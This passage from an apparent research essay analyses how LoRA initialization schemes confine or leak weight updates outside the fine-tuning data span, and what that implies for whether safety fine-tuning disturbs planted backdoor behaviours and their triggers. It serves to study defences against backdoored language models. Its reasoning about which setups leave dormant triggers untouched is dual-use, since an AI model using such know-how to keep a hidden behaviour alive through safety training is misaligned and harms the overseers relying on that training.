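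Even a behaviour with a simple threshold can become less frequent on average. Planted behaviours often appear on nearly every triggered input, so their attack success rate can fall much further than it can rise, and symmetric random changes in the underlying response lower the average rate. The size of the drop depends on how far the response normally exceeds its threshold. If this margin is two standard deviations of the disturbance, the response falls below the threshold in only about 2% of random draws. A strongly trained backdoor probably has a larger margin, but a weakly trained one may not.

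Random compression measurably affects what a model learns. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails and then tried to infer which emails had been in the training data. The attack's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.876 after full fine-tuning, 0.757 after LoRA and 0.614 after LoRA with a frozen $A$. The models' predictions also became less accurate in the same order, so weaker learning could account for much of the drop in AUC. The random-damage prediction requires harm to a mechanism that existed before fine-tuning, and this experiment concerns newly learned details, so it gives that prediction little support.

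The mirror-image argument also gives a way to test the two predictions against each other. After training, one can delete the off-span part of $A$, or in practice the part along directions that are very weak in the data. This barely affects the layer's outputs on the training inputs but removes the random response to the trigger. Putting the deleted part back with its sign reversed produces the opposite disturbance at the same strength. If the sign matters, the original and reversed versions should shift the dormant behaviour in opposite directions relative to the version with the part deleted. If random damage matters more, both versions should weaken the dormant behaviour.

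## How much of the random start survives in trained adapters

The estimate that a rank-16 adapter changes an off-span direction by about a quarter of its trained effect assumed that $A$ stays at its random starting value, $A_0$. In ordinary LoRA training, $A$ also moves, usually under Adam. If $A$ moves far enough towards the data, the adapter will respond mostly to directions it has learned, and the random ones may have little effect.

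### Trained adapters resemble their starting values

Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, trained adapters for RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, and compared the results. One set of runs used the same task with five random seeds, another used the same seed with four different language tasks, and a third varied both.

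Comparing the matrices entry by entry would be misleading, because multiplying $B$ by an invertible matrix and $A$ by its inverse leaves $BA$ unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared the sets of directions that the matrices cover. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ have orthonormal rows spanning the row spaces of two trained $A$ matrices, the similarity is

$$\frac{\|Q_1Q_2^\top\|_F^2}{r}.$$

The overlap between the two row spaces equals 1 when they coincide and averages $r/d$ for two unrelated random matrices. At rank 8 in a layer of width 1,024, that average is below 0.01.

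The trained $A$ matrices were similar when they started from the same seed, even after training on different tasks, and dissimilar when they started from different seeds, even after training on the same task. The $B$ matrices depended on the task instead. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) reports the same pattern for $A$ in a larger model, LLaMA2-7B. The similarity between $A$ matrices came largely from the shared seed, but some developers had taken it as a sign of shared knowledge and reused one $A$ across several adapters.

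This isn't a special property of $A$. When Zhu and colleagues started $A$ at zero and $B$ at random values, the pattern reversed too.

The similarity measure has a serious limitation, though, because it gives every direction in the row space equal weight, however strongly the adapter uses it. Suppose training adds one strong new direction to $A$, so that each row receives some multiple of it. Any combination of rows in which those multiples cancel is unchanged from the start, so $r-1$ of the $r$ original directions remain. Two runs from the same seed then share at least $r-2$ directions, which gives a similarity of at least 0.75 at rank 8. Two runs on the same task from different seeds might share only the new direction, which gives a similarity of about 0.13. These results would look much like those Zhu and colleagues found, even if nearly all of the adapter's effect came from the new direction.

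### Freezing A costs little accuracy

If training barely needs to change $A$, a developer should be able to freeze it. On seven language-understanding tasks, Zhu and colleagues got an average score of 87.4 from a rank-8 adapter with a frozen random $A$, and 87.2 when they trained both matrices. Training $A$ alone, with a frozen random $B$, gave 85.1. The gap was widest on judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the scores were 67.5 and 58.7.

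The distribution used to draw the frozen $B$ mattered a lot. The average was 85.1 when $B$ had orthonormal columns, but 64.4 when it had the uniform random entries that LoRA code normally uses for $A$. Freezing $A$ can also lower scores. On a news summarisation test, with equal numbers of trained parameters, freezing $A$ scored 42.9 on a measure of word overlap, against 43.8 for training both matrices.

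A frozen random $A$ can work because $B$ only has to work with $A$'s outputs on the training inputs. Zhu and colleagues show that if those inputs span at most $r$ dimensions, almost any random $A$, paired with a suitable $B$, can reproduce any trained adapter's outputs on them. The two adapters' outputs can still differ on inputs outside that span. If the trained $A$ maps a direction $v$ outside the span to zero, the trained adapter's output for $v$ is zero, while the output of the adapter with the random $A$ is generally nonzero. Task accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much of the random off-span response is left.

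In *LoRA-FA*, Zhang and colleagues extended the result to larger models. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama3-8B with a frozen $A$ at rank 64 scored 75.3 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 71.3 for standard LoRA and 78.2 for full fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B scored 84.5, compared with 82.4 for standard LoRA. But their method also corrects the gradient of $B$, so the improvement over standard LoRA doesn't come from freezing alone.

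Zhang and colleagues' theoretical argument for freezing is weaker than it looks. They claim that one can approximately rewrite a trained update using $A_0$ in place of the trained $A$. For a trained $A$ with independent Gaussian entries, they calculate that the best rewriting leaves an expected squared error of $r(d-r)$. The total squared size of such an $A$ averages $rd$, so the rewriting preserves only $r/d$ of it, or about 3% at width 4,096 and rank 128. They call the error per dimension small, but the other 97% of the squared size is lost. The approximation is good only if training leaves the important directions of $A$ close to where they started, which is the point in question.

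The share $r/d$ also describes how much of a gradient an adapter can use when $A$ is random and frozen. For a gradient $\delta x^\top$ and an $A$ with orthonormal rows, the closest step that training $B$ alone can produce keeps a fraction $\|Ax\|^2/\|x\|^2$ of the gradient's squared size. Over random orientations of $A$, this fraction averages $r/d$ for every $x$, so no input is systematically excluded. A fixed $A$ built from singular vectors of the pretrained weights, as in the method PiSSA, doesn't guarantee this. If PiSSA's $A$ were frozen, the adapter could learn nothing from an $x$ orthogonal to its rows.

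An adapter that can't learn from a direction can't disturb it either, which could be an advantage or a drawback for dormant behaviours. A random $A$, by contrast, usually overlaps slightly with any trigger direction.

Freezing $A$ preserves its random starting values, so if random off-span changes did a lot of damage, frozen adapters should do badly on unfamiliar inputs. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on one visual domain and tested it on others. At rank 8, freezing $A$ raised accuracy on the unfamiliar domains from 56.4% to 75.8% in one collection and from 74.5% to 77.7% in a second, but lowered it from 75.6% to 72.6% in a third. These results suggest that the random part isn't generally destructive. The experiment is a weak test for triggers, because unfamiliar images still share many input directions with familiar ones.

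### How far training moves A

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that LoRA's official code uses the same uniform starting entries as the PEFT library. In a layer of width 4,096, the entries have a standard deviation of about 0.009. One Adam step at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ moves an entry by roughly 0.0001. If every step had the same sign, 1,000 steps would move it by 0.1, or eleven times the standard deviation. If the signs were random, it would typically move by only 0.003, a third of the standard deviation.

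Real training probably falls between these extremes. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, and their runs on the smallest tasks took roughly a thousand steps. With Adam, each entry could have moved by up to about 0.5, nearly 30 times the default starting size in a layer of width 1,024. But if the entries had moved by even three times their starting size, in unrelated directions for different tasks, the similarity between runs from the same seed would have dropped to about 0.01. Since the matrices stayed visibly similar, they must have moved much less than the maximum, or mostly along a few directions.

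Zhang and colleagues found some direct evidence that the entries of $A$ move during training by plotting them in Llama3-8B before and after ordinary LoRA training. The entries started with a uniform distribution and, in most types of layer, shifted towards a bell curve while keeping traces of the original shape. That would be hard to explain unless many entries had moved by an amount comparable to their starting size. The bell shape was strong in the down-projection layers. These layers have the widest inputs in the model, so the default formula gives them the smallest starting entries, and the same amount of movement would obscure the starting distribution more.

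For off-span changes, the size of the entries matters less than how much $A$'s response to the training data grows. Return to the case of a single training direction $x$ and an off-span direction $v$, both of length 1, and suppose that the output errors always lie along one direction $u$. Under plain gradient descent, $A_tx$ remains a multiple of $A_0x$, and $B_t = ub_t^\top$, where $b_t$ is also a multiple of $A_0x$. The off-span rule still gives $A_tv = A_0v$, so relative to the trained effect, the typical off-span change is

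$$\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\cdot\frac{\|A_0x\|}{\|A_tx\|}.$$

If $A$'s response to $x$ doubles, the relative off-span change halves. The random response to $v$ is still there, but the adapter can learn the task with a smaller $B$, which amplifies that response less.

During training, $\|A_tx\|$ can grow to several times its starting value, which is typically 0.036 at width 4,096 and rank 16. With small steps and the same learning rate for both matrices, $\|A_tx\|^2 - \|b_t\|^2$ stays constant, so the two norms must grow together. If $s = 2$ and the task requires an output change of 0.1, $\|A_tx\|\,\|b_t\|$ must reach 0.05. This requires $\|A_tx\|$ to grow to about 0.225, six times its starting value. The typical off-span change then falls from 25% of the trained effect to 4%.

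Adam can make $A$'s response to the data grow much faster. A step of 0.0001 in each of 4,096 coordinates has length 0.0064, nearly as large as the typical component of a row of $A_0$ along $x$, which is 0.009. If the errors keep the same sign, Adam pushes every row of $A$ towards a stronger response to $x$, and the learned response exceeds the random one within two or three steps. But Adam's sign-like steps also have an off-span part, as in full fine-tuning. The table estimates both for rank 16, assuming the coordinates of $x$ look like independent draws from a bell curve.

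| Adam steps taken by A | Off-span change from the random start, relative to the trained effect | Off-span change from Adam's own movement, relative to the trained effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The first figure is 31% rather than 25% because Adam makes the entries of $B$ equal in size. After about 40 steps, Adam itself contributes more to the off-span change than the random start does. Full fine-tuning with Adam has an off-span change of about 1.2% in this example, almost the same as LoRA's final value.

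The table shows how quickly the random start can fade, but it assumes a single input with a constant error, which no real dataset has, so it doesn't show the usual rate. At the other extreme, if unrelated inputs pushed $A$ in unrelated directions, the typical movement of 0.003 would leave the random entries dominant. Based on the histograms and the similarity measurements, my best guess is that most directions of $A_0$ survive training but the adapter's strongest learned directions have outgrown them. If so, the 25% figure overstates the relative off-span change in a typical trained adapter. One could check this by comparing the strength of the trained $A$'s response to the main directions in the data with its response to directions that the data barely contain.

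### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce different numbers of intruder dimensions, a difference that at first looks like a trace of the random start. An intruder dimension is a singular vector of a fine-tuned weight matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. They compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the original ones and added up the intruders across the model.

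Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders among those ten, but LoRA consistently did, at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa-base and up to at least 256 in LLaMA2-7B. The intruders disappeared at rank 2,048 in a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics. Higher learning rates produced more of them.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether intruders do harm. They scaled down the strongest intruder in each matrix and measured forgetting, the increase in the model's loss on text like its original training data. In a rank-256 LLaMA2-7B adapter trained on mathematics, reducing the intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Scaling down original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit was specific to the intruders. In a rank-16 adapter for the same task, reducing the intruders by the same amount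 removed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered test accuracy by 15%.

An intruder can arise without a random off-span change. One would expect such a change to add an unfamiliar direction that harms old abilities, and Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that adding a strong enough random vector to a weight matrix creates an intruder. But they count intruders by comparing left singular vectors, which describe the layer's outputs, whereas off-span changes concern its inputs. With the default start, $B$ learns the adapter's output directions from the training errors, so a new output direction need not contain anything random. The definition of an intruder also does not involve the fine-tuning data, so an intruder may respond mainly to inputs in that data.

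A better test is to freeze the random $A$. When Shuttleworth and colleagues did this and trained only $B$, the number of strong intruders dropped sharply, whereas they should have remained if the random start caused them. They suggest that multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates the differences in strength between directions. This fits the joint growth of $A$ and $B$ described above, which makes a few learned directions dominate. On this reading, intruders appear where $A$ has moved away from its random start.

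Their other comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the random start. PiSSA has no random $A$, but it still produced many intruders. Standard LoRA produced nearly the same number of intruders with five different random seeds, but this is weak evidence either way, since different random matrices could disturb different directions but the same number of them. I think intruder dimensions are compatible with random off-span changes but aren't good evidence for them. A more direct experiment would split the input side of each intruder into a part that the fine-tuning data contain and a part that they don't, and scale down each part separately.

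Results from training on several tasks in sequence are harder to interpret. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, although it usually forgets less after a single task. Intruder dimensions accumulated, but each new adapter also started with a new random $A$, so either could have caused the loss.

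*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) argues more directly against the random start. In its simplified model of a network that learns two tasks in turn, the default $A$ can act as a fixed random projection that disrupts what the network learned from the first task, and a different starting scheme avoids this. The result gives theoretical support to the prediction that random changes can damage an existing mechanism. The first task is like a dormant behaviour because later training doesn't rehearse it, but its inputs may overlap with the second task's inputs much more than a rare trigger would.

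## Reversing the start: zero A and random B

A developer can swap the two starting values so that $A$ begins at zero and $B$ with random values. The product $BA$ is still zero, so training still begins from the original model. Researchers call this start Init[B] and the default Init[A]. Under plain gradient descent, the swap confines the weight update to the data span as strictly as full fine-tuning does.

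### The proof

Each step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of the training input to every row of $A$. If $A$ starts at zero, nothing else ever enters it:

$$A_t = -\eta s \sum_{\tau<t} (B_\tau^\top \delta_\tau)\, x_\tau^\top .$$

Every row of $A_t$ therefore lies in the data span. For an off-span direction $v$, $A_tv = 0$ at every step, so the adapter's output $sB_tA_tv$ is also zero. The random values in $B$ affect only the coefficients $B_\tau^\top\delta_\tau$, so the result holds for any $B$, trained or frozen. It also holds with momentum and weight decay, because $W_0$ is frozen and the decay acts only on the adapter.

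If the training data have a small component along $v$, the adapter's response to $v$ includes only what it learned from that component, without the random term $A_0v$ of the default start.

The earlier example has input $x = (3,1,0)$ and error $\delta = (2,-1)$. If a rank-1 adapter with $s = 1$ starts from $B_0 = (0.6,\ 0.2)^\top$, then $B_0^\top\delta = 1$ and the first step sets $A$ to $-\eta(3,1,0)$. The weight change has rows $-\eta(1.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$ and $-\eta(0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0)$, so the response to $v = (1,-3,0)$ stays the same. For $x$, full fine-tuning would lower the first output and raise the second, but this adapter lowers both because at first it can change the output only along $B_0$.

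This start moves the randomness from the input side to the output side. The first weight change is $-\eta s^2 B_0B_0^\top \delta x^\top$, and in a layer with 4,096 outputs and a rank-16 adapter, about 99.6% of its squared size lies in output directions other than $\delta$. This can affect dormant behaviours because a triggered input also has an ordinary part, $x$, and the adapter's response to $x$ now has random components. Training corrects these components where they raise the loss on the safety data, but a dormant behaviour may depend on outputs that those data don't constrain. The zero-A start therefore removes the random response to $v$ but may still disturb the behaviour through $x$.

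### Two zeros, and Adam

Starting both matrices at zero would also confine the adapter, but then neither would ever change. Hayou and colleagues call this point a saddle because changing both matrices together can raise or lower the loss. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) also objects that $B$ receives no input while $A$ is zero. If $B$ starts with random values, this problem lasts only one step, because $A$ changes on the first step and $B$ can change on the second.

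With Adam, weight updates still reach outside the span of the training data, because Adam's sign-like steps move the rows of $A$ out of that span. For a single training input, the relative leakage is the same as in full fine-tuning with Adam, so starting $A$ at zero removes only the leakage caused by a random $A$.

### Why developers start with a random A

Hayou and colleagues compared the two starts by working out how large a learning rate each one allows as layers get wider. They analyse one adapter on a square layer of width $n$, trained on one example for a fixed number of steps. The input $x$ has coordinates of order 1, and each Adam-like step changes every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$. Each step therefore changes the entries of $B$ by about $\eta$ and the entries of $Ax$ by about $\eta n$, because the changes to $n$ weights add up in each entry of $Ax$.

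With a random $A$, $B$ starts at zero and $A_0x$ is of order 1. After a few steps at learning rate $\eta$, $B$ is of order $\eta$ and the adapter's output is of order $\eta \cdot \max(1, \eta n)$. The output stays bounded as the layer width $n$ grows only if $\eta$ shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$. With a zero $A$, $B$ starts with entries of order 1, so the output is of order $\eta n$ and $\eta$ must shrink at least as fast as $n^{-1}$.

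| At the largest stable learning rate | Random A, zero B | Zero A, random B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1}$ |
| Entries of $Ax$ after a few steps | $n^{1/2}$ | 1 |
| Entries of $B$ at the start | 0 | 1 |
| Change in $B$ per step | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1}$ |

Under the zero-A start, $B$ barely moves relative to its starting size, and in the limit of infinite width the adapter learns as if $B$ were frozen. The random-A start trains both matrices but makes the internal features $Ax$ very large, which can cause numerical problems even though the small $B$ keeps the output moderate. The best learning rate for a random $A$ should therefore lie between $n^{-1}$ and $n^{-1/2}$. At width 4,096 these bounds differ by a factor of 64, but the theory leaves out constants that depend on the task, so it doesn't predict the gap for any particular model.

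To test this, Hayou and colleagues generated 1,000 training examples with a small "teacher" network, then used rank-4 adapters to fine-tune "student" networks of widths from 128 to 8,192 on those examples. At widths of about 512 and above, the best learning rate was larger with a random $A$ than with a random $B$. At width 8,192, the students with a random $A$ had much larger internal features and a lower training loss, as the theory predicts.

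The results on language models are more mixed. On MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), RoBERTa-large, which has a width of 1,024, reached 90.69% with a random $A$ at its best learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$, and 89.47% with a zero $A$ at its best rate of $10^{-5}$. However, $10^{-5}$ was the lowest rate tested for this model, so the zero-A start might have done better at a rate outside the search, and the measured accuracy gap may overstate the real one. On QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question), the random-A start was again more accurate, but both starts had the same best rate.

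When trained on Flan-v2, a collection of instructions, Llama-7B had the same best learning rate for both starts, and the random-A start scored only slightly higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The learning rates in that search were up to five times apart, which could hide a real difference. The case for the default seems to be a modest gain in accuracy, some of which may come from the choice of learning rates.

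### One learning rate for two matrices

The disadvantage of a zero $A$ comes partly from training both matrices at the same learning rate. *LoRA+* (2024) proposes a much larger rate for $B$ than for $A$. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Zero Initialization*, note that this lets the zero-A start train both matrices effectively without its output growing with width. The confinement proof doesn't depend on the learning rates, so it still applies.

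The theory also concerns Adam, whereas exact confinement requires plain gradient descent. Li and colleagues repeat the analysis for gradient descent in a toy model with a single output, where neither standard start meets their conditions. But the conditions do allow $A$ to start at zero if the size of $B$ shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ instead of staying constant. So, at least in that toy model, an adapter can be strictly confined and still train both matrices well.

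In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) found that with the zero-A start and $s = 1$, the best learning rate hardly depended on the rank and was close to the best rate for full fine-tuning in most of the models they tested. The zero-A start also tolerated overly large rates better. Chen et al. draw the entries of $B_0$ with variance $1/r$, so $B_0B_0^\top$ averages to the identity matrix and the average first update of plain gradient descent equals that of full fine-tuning. This may be why the best rates are close.

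They also conclude that, at high ranks, a random $A$ behaves as if it were frozen. That would mean the random off-span response persists, but their formulas don't support reading "frozen" literally. At width 4,096, rank 16 and $s = 1$, the formulas imply that $Ax$ grows to around 16 times its random starting size, ignoring constants. The learned part of $A$ would then dominate its response to the training data.

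### Shrinking the random start

A less drastic option is to keep $B$ at zero and make the random $A$ much smaller. Liao and Yu (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, reduce the standard deviation of $A$'s entries from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$, a factor of 64 at width 4,096. By the off-span rule, the change is then also 64 times smaller for the same $B_t$. Training still gets going despite the tiny values because Adam normalises the gradients.

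They also measured how much of an adapter's output comes from its random start, by splitting it into two parts:

$$sB_tA_tx = sB_tA_0x + sB_t(A_t - A_0)x .$$

When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B, the first part was larger with the default start, and the second part dominated with the smaller start. The default result is evidence against learned directions usually outgrowing the random ones, and it makes an off-span change near the $1/\sqrt r$ estimate more plausible. But in their accuracy tests on these models, they held the learning rate of $A$ at $10^{-5}$, a fiftieth of the rate in Zhu and colleagues' runs, so $A$ may move much further in other people's adapters.

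Liao and Yu call the first part noise, which is misleading because an adapter with a frozen $A$ consists entirely of that part and can learn tasks about as well as an ordinary one. Still, shrinking this part didn't reduce accuracy in their tests. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3-8B with the default start peaked at 76.4% with $s = 3$ and fell to 72.0% with $s = 12$. With the smaller start, it reached 77.5% with $s = 10$ and stayed at 77.3% with $s = 12$. Most of their learning-rate sweeps were single runs, so small differences within the sweeps mean little.

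### Starting both matrices away from zero

Li and colleagues go the other way and start both matrices at random values of equal variance, a scheme they call Init[AB]. They claim three advantages:

- **Stability:** the adapter's output neither explodes nor vanishes as the layer gets wider.
- **Efficiency:** training $A$ and training $B$ both contribute to what the adapter learns.
- **Robustness:** learning suffers less when the learning rate is too low.

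By their analysis, the default start already has the first two properties, so Init[AB] adds only robustness. With the default start, $B$ is proportional to the learning rate it shares with $A$, so halving that rate quarters the contribution from each step of $A$. If $B$ starts away from zero, the contribution only halves. In their tests on T5-Base, a small language model, Init[AB] raised accuracy by up to 10% at low learning rates and by about 1% near the best rate.

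The product $sB_0A_0$ is no longer zero, so the adapter would alter the model before any training. The default setup subtracts this product from the pretrained weights, which restores the original model at the first step but doesn't confine the update. By the off-span rule, the response along $v$ still changes by $s(B_t - B_0)A_0v$ as $B$ moves.

Under plain gradient descent, everything the adapter learns through $A$ stays in the data span, so only learning through $B$ leaks in this way. In a square layer with equal variances, the two matrices contribute equally, on average, to the first step's change along $\delta$. The typical off-span change in that step is therefore $1/(2\sqrt r)$ of the trained effect, or 12.5% at rank 16, half the figure for the default start.

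Li and colleagues also tried leaving the product $B_0A_0$ in. The response along $v$ then differs from the original model's by $sB_tA_0v$, which includes a random change, $sB_0A_0v$, that is present before training begins. If both matrices have standard deviation $\beta/\sqrt n$, this initial change grows with $\beta^2$. In a layer of width 4,096 with rank 16 and $s = 1$, a typical input with coordinates of order 1 gives a change of about 0.06 per output coordinate at $\beta = 1$ and 4 at $\beta = 8$. In their experiments, leaving the product in made no noticeable difference at moderate values of $\beta$, but accuracy dropped sharply once $\beta$ reached 8.

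This experiment gives some indirect evidence that moderate random changes don't break the mechanisms behind ordinary skills. The product perturbs the layer's response to ordinary inputs as well as off-span ones, yet T5-Base kept its initial performance on several language tasks unless the perturbation was very large. A dormant behaviour could be more fragile, particularly if it was weakly trained.

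Starting both matrices at random values also has a drawback. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* lists unstable training as a common problem with non-zero starts. Liao and Yu point out that the internal features $Ax$ grow with width at the shared learning rate Init[AB] requires, and they found that Init[AB] performed worse at large $\beta$. Li and colleagues acknowledge the growth and show that separate learning rates would prevent it.

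These studies measured task performance, training loss or the size of internal features, and none tested behaviour on off-span inputs. So it is unknown whether a zero-A adapter preserves dormant behaviours better than a default one. A fair test would tune the learning rate separately for each start and compare models that had learned the safety data equally well. Otherwise, a dormant behaviour might survive under the zero-A start only because the adapter had learned less.

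## Building A from the fine-tuning data

The update can stay inside the data span even when $A$ starts at nonzero values. Under plain gradient descent, the off-span change is $s(B_t - B_0)A_0v$, which is zero if every row of $A_0$ is a linear combination of training inputs. Data-aligned starts meet this condition because they build $A$ from the activations or gradients of the fine-tuning data. Researchers designed them to make adapters learn faster, and keeping the update inside the span is a by-product.

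### EVA: the directions of greatest variance

*Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning via Explained Variance Adaptation* (Paischer, Hauzenberger et al., 2025) introduced EVA, a method for choosing the adapter's starting values. EVA runs batches of fine-tuning data through the unmodified model and stacks each layer's input vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. Singular value decomposition of $X$ then gives orthogonal input directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$, sorted by how strongly they appear in the data. The first $r$ directions become the rows of $A$, and $B$ starts at zero. To save memory, EVA updates the decomposition batch by batch until the directions stop changing.

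Each of these directions satisfies $w_j = X^\top u_j / \sigma_j$, where $\sigma_j$ is its singular value and $u_j$ a list of weights, one for each input. So $w_j$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. If $v$ is orthogonal to all of them, then $Xv = 0$, and

$$w_j \cdot v = \frac{u_j^\top X v}{\sigma_j} = 0 .$$

So $A_0v = 0$, and plain gradient descent never changes the response along $v$. For the earlier input $x = (3,1,0)$, a rank-1 adapter starts with $A_0 = (3,1,0)/\sqrt{10}$, which maps $v = (1,-3,0)$ to zero. With $s = 1$, its first step is the same as in full fine-tuning, because $A_0^\top A_0$ leaves $x$ unchanged.

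The proof holds exactly in the first adapted layer. In later layers, fine-tuning gradually changes the inputs, so the directions EVA measured at the start may lie slightly outside the span of the changed inputs. The response along $v$ then stays fixed only if $v$ is orthogonal to both the original and the changed inputs.

When the data cover the whole input space, EVA still limits the response to weak directions. Let $m(v)$ be the root-mean-square overlap between the inputs and a direction $v$ of length 1. Then

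$$\|A_0v\| \le \frac{m(v)}{m(w_r)},$$

since $m(v)^2$ is at least $m(w_r)^2\|A_0v\|^2$. If the data contain $v$ a thousandth as strongly as the last direction that EVA selected, the adapter's initial response to $v$ is at most a thousandth of its response to that direction. A random $A$ responds to both about equally.

Paischer and colleagues prove that EVA's choice captures the most activation variance possible with $r$ directions, and that it maximises the expected squared gradient of $B$ at the start of training. The second result holds only if the size of the output error is unrelated to the input. It also doesn't guarantee that the chosen directions are useful for the task, because activations can vary a lot in ways unrelated to the right answer.

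### LoRA-GA and LoRA-One: the directions of the gradient

LoRA-GA takes the errors into account. In its first step, Wang, Yu and Li (2024), in *LoRA-GA*, compute the full fine-tuning gradient $G$ on a sample of the training data and decompose it as

$$G = \sum_i g_i\,u_iw_i^\top ,$$

with the strongest terms first. The input directions $w_1, \dots, w_r$ become the rows of $A$, and the output directions $u_{r+1}, \dots, u_{2r}$ become the columns of $B$, with the same scaling constant for both. The product $sB_0A_0$ isn't zero, so LoRA-GA subtracts it from the frozen weights. The model then starts with its original outputs.

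The two matrices use different terms of the gradient so that the first step can cover more of it. That step changes the weights by approximately

$$-\eta s^2\left(GA_0^\top A_0 + B_0B_0^\top G\right).$$

The first part keeps the $r$ strongest terms of $G$, and the second part keeps the next $r$. A rank-16 adapter can therefore reproduce the 32 strongest terms in its first step. Wang and colleagues prove that this is the closest possible match to a fixed multiple of the full gradient.

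Every row of $G$ is a weighted sum of training inputs, and $w_i = G^\top u_i/g_i$ is a weighted sum of those rows. So $A_0v = 0$ for every off-span $v$, provided that the selected terms have non-zero strength. After $t$ steps of plain gradient descent, the layer's response is

$$(W_0 - sB_0A_0)v + sB_tA_tv = W_0v .$$

The subtraction changes the frozen weights but not their response to $v$.

LoRA-One also builds both matrices from the first gradient. According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutière, 2026), it deliberately leaves the product in place so that training begins from weights better suited to the task. This changes the model before the first training step, but $sB_0A_0v$ is zero for any off-span direction $v$, so the change doesn't affect those directions either.

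When the data barely contain a direction $v$, LoRA-GA's bound is weaker than EVA's. The response of LoRA-GA's input directions to $v$ is at most $\|Gv\|/g_r$. The numerator is then small, but $g_r$ may be small too, because a few terms often dominate a gradient. If so, the last rows of $A$ can point largely towards directions that are weak in the data.

### Corrections for curvature

Two newer methods rescale the gradient before choosing directions from it, because a weight change of a given size affects the model's predictions more along some directions than others. Both divide by the strength of the data along each direction, which could undo some of the protection for directions the data represents weakly.

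*LoRA-DA* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) chooses the $A$ that should bring the fine-tuned weights closest to those of an ideal model for the task. It estimates the ideal weight change by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. It also penalizes directions in which a finite training set gives an unreliable estimate.

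With their approximation of the Fisher matrix, the effect on weak directions is fairly easy to see. Suppose that $w$ is one of the data's principal directions and that errors on different outputs are uncorrelated. LoRA-DA then scores $w$ by

$$\frac{1}{m(w)^2}\sum_i \frac{1}{\tau_i}\left(\frac1N - c_i^2\right),$$

and prefers low scores. Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\tau_i$ is the mean squared error signal at output $i$, and $c_i$ is the correlation between that signal and the input's component along $w$. The score is negative, and so favourable, when the correlations are stronger than the noise level $1/N$. Dividing by $m(w)^2$ magnifies both the penalty and the benefit for weak directions. A faint direction with no consistent relation to the errors gets a heavy penalty, while a faint direction that predicts the errors well can beat a strong one.

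The penalty may be too small to exclude chance correlations. In the mathematics experiments, $N$ is 100,000, so a squared correlation of 0.00001 is enough for a favourable score. But LoRA-DA estimates its statistics from only 256 examples, where correlations of that size easily arise by chance. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 55.0% to 53.3%, but this doesn't show which directions the penalty had excluded.

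The theory assumes an invertible Fisher matrix, so it does not cover directions that are completely absent from the data, which make the matrix singular. The usual numerical remedies keep $A$ inside the data span. Adding a small constant before inverting gives an absent direction a large penalty and no benefit. A pseudo-inverse ignores absent directions and gives them a score of zero, so any direction with a negative score ranks ahead of them. As long as at least $r$ directions in the data score better than an absent direction $v$, $A_0v = 0$ and plain gradient descent stays confined to the data span. LoRA-DA also starts $B$ at a non-zero value and leaves the product $B_0A_0$ in the model's weights, but this has no effect along $v$ for the same reason as in LoRA-One.

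Zheng and Proutière's curvature-guided initialization, CG-LoRA, is meant to match the predictions of full fine-tuning rather than its weight changes. It divides the gradient by the data's strength along each input direction and does the same on the output side. It then selects the $r$ strongest terms and divides by the strengths again. It uses only directions with non-zero strength, which all lie in the data span, so $A_0v = 0$ here too.

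A small example shows how differently these methods treat weak directions. Suppose a layer has one output, and one direction in its inputs is ten times as strong as another. The components along these directions are uncorrelated with each other and equally correlated with the error. A rank-1 adapter then starts with the following row, scaled to length 1.

| Source of the row | Strong direction | Weak direction | Absent direction |
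|---|---|---|---|
| Activation variance (EVA) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient (LoRA-GA, LoRA-One) | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Curvature-corrected gradient (CG-LoRA, and LoRA-DA without its penalty) | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0 |

The curvature correction therefore keeps $A$ within the span of the data, but can point it mostly towards a direction that barely appears in the data. This is reasonable, because a layer needs a large weight on a weak input to correct an error through it, and full fine-tuning would eventually learn that weight too.

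The published experiments with CG-LoRA don't test this effect. To save computation, Zheng and Proutière keep only eight input directions, approximately the strongest ones, which matches the number of rows in $A$. $A$ therefore has to span all eight directions no matter how the method rescales them. The final step depends only on which directions $A$ and $B$ span, so the curvature correction cancels out. As the pseudocode is written, the method is equivalent to taking the plain gradient and restricting it to the main directions of the activations and of the output sensitivities.

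### How much accuracy the data directions add

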